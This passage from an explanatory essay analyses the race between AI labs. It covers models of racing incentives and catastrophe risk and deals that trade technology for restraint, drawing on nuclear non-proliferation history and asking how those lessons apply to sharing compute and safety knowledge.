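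Some middle-power plans also involve sharing results. Public AI's *Airbus for AI* is named after the aircraft maker that European governments set up to compete with Boeing, and an article in Gulf Times describes a lab of this kind that would give away its base models. If the lab were behind the frontier, publishing its work would not reveal anything the leaders had kept private, so they could still race each other for a lead. But free models might reduce the leaders' profits, and therefore the reward for winning. They would also help developers further behind catch up, which could intensify the race.

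#### What the 69 months depend on

Gan describes his inputs as illustrative. The 18-month takeoff and the 75 percent chance of catastrophe come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and are judgments rather than measurements. Because he fits $\kappa$ to an assumed racing pace, the model can't predict how fast labs will race.

The results change considerably with the inputs. A common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe by 69 percentage points if that chance is 75 percent at full speed, but by 21 points, to about 4 percent, if it is 25 percent. If the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, labs do not choose to spend half their compute on research at any value of $\kappa$.

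The unlimited common rule also seems unrealistic. Labs would spend 0.06 percent of their compute on capability research for nearly six years, while their total compute grew about 2,900-fold. Companies might buy fewer chips if they could hardly use them for research. The version with a 12-month limit on the delay is more believable, but it still leaves a 47 percent chance of catastrophe.

The model also fixes each lab's research share for the whole period, so labs can't speed up when they fall behind or slow down near the end. It leaves out the revenue that labs earn from customers, which would give them a reason to do less research. These simplifications make the exact numbers unreliable. The argument about publication is more reliable because it depends only on shared findings helping every lab equally.

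No government has imposed a common rule. Six companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. It covers safety controls and audits but doesn't limit speed, so in Gan's model it doesn't slow the race. In the same model, if one lab slows to the pace a common rule would set, its rivals cut their research from 50 to 35 percent of compute, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. A cautious consortium without power over outsiders could expect a similar partial effect.

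### Technology in return for restraint

A leader may be able to secure a rival's restraint by sharing technology, without merging with it. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) analyses a pact in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one dangerous kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear technology and checks that they don't use it for weapons.

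The simplest alternative would be for the leader to pay the laggard to stay out of the race. But once the leader is far enough ahead, the laggard can no longer threaten to rejoin, so the leader has no reason to keep paying. The laggard foresees this and refuses the deal. Sharing technology works better because it keeps the laggard close enough to resume racing if the leader breaks its promise. Stafford and Trager also find that the pact can hold even if neither side can monitor the other perfectly.

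When the rewards for winning are high, the pact works only if the gap between the rivals is neither too small nor too large. A simplified, one-time version of the bargain shows why. Let $V$ be the value of winning and $p$ the laggard's chance of winning if it races. The shared technology is worth $s$ to the laggard, and the leader loses $\ell$ by sharing it. If the laggard stops, the leader also avoids harm $h$ from accidents. Suppose the laggard's research pays for itself through useful products, so the laggard will race unless it gets a better offer.

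The laggard accepts if the technology is worth at least as much as its chance of winning, so $s\ge pV$. The leader makes the offer if it gains at least as much as it gives up, so $pV+h\ge\ell$. Both conditions hold when

$$\frac{\ell-h}{V}\le p\le\frac{s}{V}$$

With a prize of 100, $s=20$, $\ell=15$ and $h=5$, the bargain works if the laggard has between a 10 and a 20 percent chance of winning. At 30 percent, the gap is too small, because the laggard would be giving up a chance worth 30 for technology worth 20. At 5 percent, the gap is too large, because the leader would lose 15 from the bargain and gain only 10, with 5 from removing the laggard's threat and 5 from avoiding accidents. The leader therefore refuses the bargain, and the laggard keeps racing.

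The limits disappear in some cases. If accidents would lower the leader's payoff by 15 or more, it is willing to share with a laggard no matter how far behind the laggard is. If the prize is worth only 40, even an evenly matched rival would accept.

This gives an unusual reason to think that helping a laggard could calm a race. A middle-power club that raised its chance of winning from 5 to 15 percent would become threatening enough for the leader to offer a deal. Forethought similarly lists the threat of an "Airbus for AGI" among the ways allies might persuade the United States to share control. But help that took a laggard from 15 to 30 percent would do harm, because the laggard would then prefer to race.

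Forethought proposes the same kind of bargain with outsiders, who would stop frontier training in return for equity and access to models. It has the same weakness that Stafford and Trager identify in cash payments. The project is meant to build a commanding lead, and outsiders could then do little if it stopped honouring the deal.

The leader could also offer a laggard compute in exchange for its promise to avoid certain work, either as chips or as access to the leader's cloud. A laggard that receives chips can keep them if the deal collapses, so it can still threaten to race. It could also secretly use them for the work it had promised to avoid. If it gets cloud access instead, the leader can monitor how much it uses and cut it off. That makes it harder for the laggard to cheat but easier for the leader to break the deal.

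### What happened with nuclear technology

Governments considered a joint developer for nuclear energy before they settled on a bargain. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would have controlled dangerous nuclear activities everywhere. *International Control of Powerful Technology*, a study of the years from 1944 to 1951, finds that such radical schemes can win broad support. Support was not enough for the Baruch Plan, because the United States wanted to keep its bombs until the controls were working, while the Soviet Union wanted the Americans to give them up first. The Soviets tested their own bomb in 1949. A leading AI country that asked rivals to stop while it kept its own models would face the same objection.

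The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, is closer to Stafford and Trager's bargain. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections in return for access to civilian nuclear technology.

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Today nine do, although by one common estimate about 40 could build them. The countries that built their first bomb after 1970 had either not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty at the time, like India, Pakistan and South Africa, or broke it and left, like North Korea.

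This record doesn't prove that the bargain worked, because many countries that signed may never have wanted a bomb, and others relied on an ally's nuclear weapons for protection. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to account for this in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016) and still found that the NPT had helped limit the spread of nuclear weapons. They estimated the effect of joining the treaty as a whole, so their result can't show how much of the restraint came from shared technology.

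#### Did civilian aid spread the bomb?

Fuhrmann's earlier work suggests that the technology shared under the bargain can help spread nuclear weapons. *Spreading Temptation* (2009) analysed more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements that pairs of countries signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received help were more likely to start a weapons programme and more likely to succeed, especially if they faced a security threat. Civilian aid trains scientists and supplies equipment, so a government that later feels threatened can build a bomb more cheaply.

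In the best-known example, India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. But India had not joined the NPT, so it received the technology without making the treaty's promise not to build nuclear weapons. The case is therefore a better warning about unconditional aid than about trading technology for that promise.

Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow came closer to testing the bargain itself in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014) by studying technical help provided through the IAEA. They found that countries receiving help with the nuclear fuel cycle, the steps that produce and process nuclear fuel, were more likely to engage in weapons programmes. The fuel cycle matters because enriching uranium and extracting plutonium can supply material for either a reactor or a bomb.

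A government that already wants a bomb has a reason to ask for civilian help first, so some of the association in these studies may exist because weapons plans led to aid. Weapons programmes are also rare, so a large relative effect can be small in absolute terms. If one country in a thousand would start a programme in a given year, doubling the risk would add one more per thousand.

Other researchers dispute how dangerous civilian technology is. Matthew Kroenig's *Importing the Bomb* (2009) emphasizes sensitive assistance, such as help with producing weapons-grade material. Nicholas Miller argues in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) that civilian programmes make a bomb technically easier but politically harder. Other countries are more likely to notice a secret weapons effort in a country with a nuclear energy programme, and sanctions hurt that country more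 because it depends on foreign suppliers.

These findings point to a tension in deals that trade technology for restraint. Stafford and Trager's bargain holds because the laggard could return to the race, and shared technology keeps that option open. Fuhrmann's results suggest that some countries take that option. On the most favourable reading of the nuclear record, a leader can share technology fairly safely if it withholds the most sensitive kinds and can see what the recipient does with the rest.

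#### Whether the lesson carries over to compute

Both conditions are harder to meet with AI. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe point out that nuclear technology has visible facilities and fairly narrow uses. AI's military and civilian uses overlap much more, and often involve identical systems. Inspectors would have to look into a country's military and economic secrets to tell the two uses apart.

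Large amounts of compute are more like an enrichment plant than a power station, because the same chips can do permitted or forbidden work. A country that receives 100,000 chips for medical research can use them to train a frontier model a month later. Access through a foreign or international data centre would be easier to supervise, since the operator can see how many chips a customer uses at once, even if it can't tell exactly what the customer is doing. Hausenloy and colleagues mention a version of MAGIC with a "compute bank" that would offer outsiders remote computing time and monitor how they used it.

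Sharing safety knowledge avoids some of these problems. The United States gave the Soviet Union basic nuclear safety and security technology between 1961 and 1963, despite their bitter rivalry, because an accidental explosion in either country could have endangered both. More complex safety devices are harder to share, since engineers may have to reveal how a weapon works to explain how to secure it. AI developers would face a similar difficulty if sharing the best way to make a model safe also revealed to rivals how to make it more capable.
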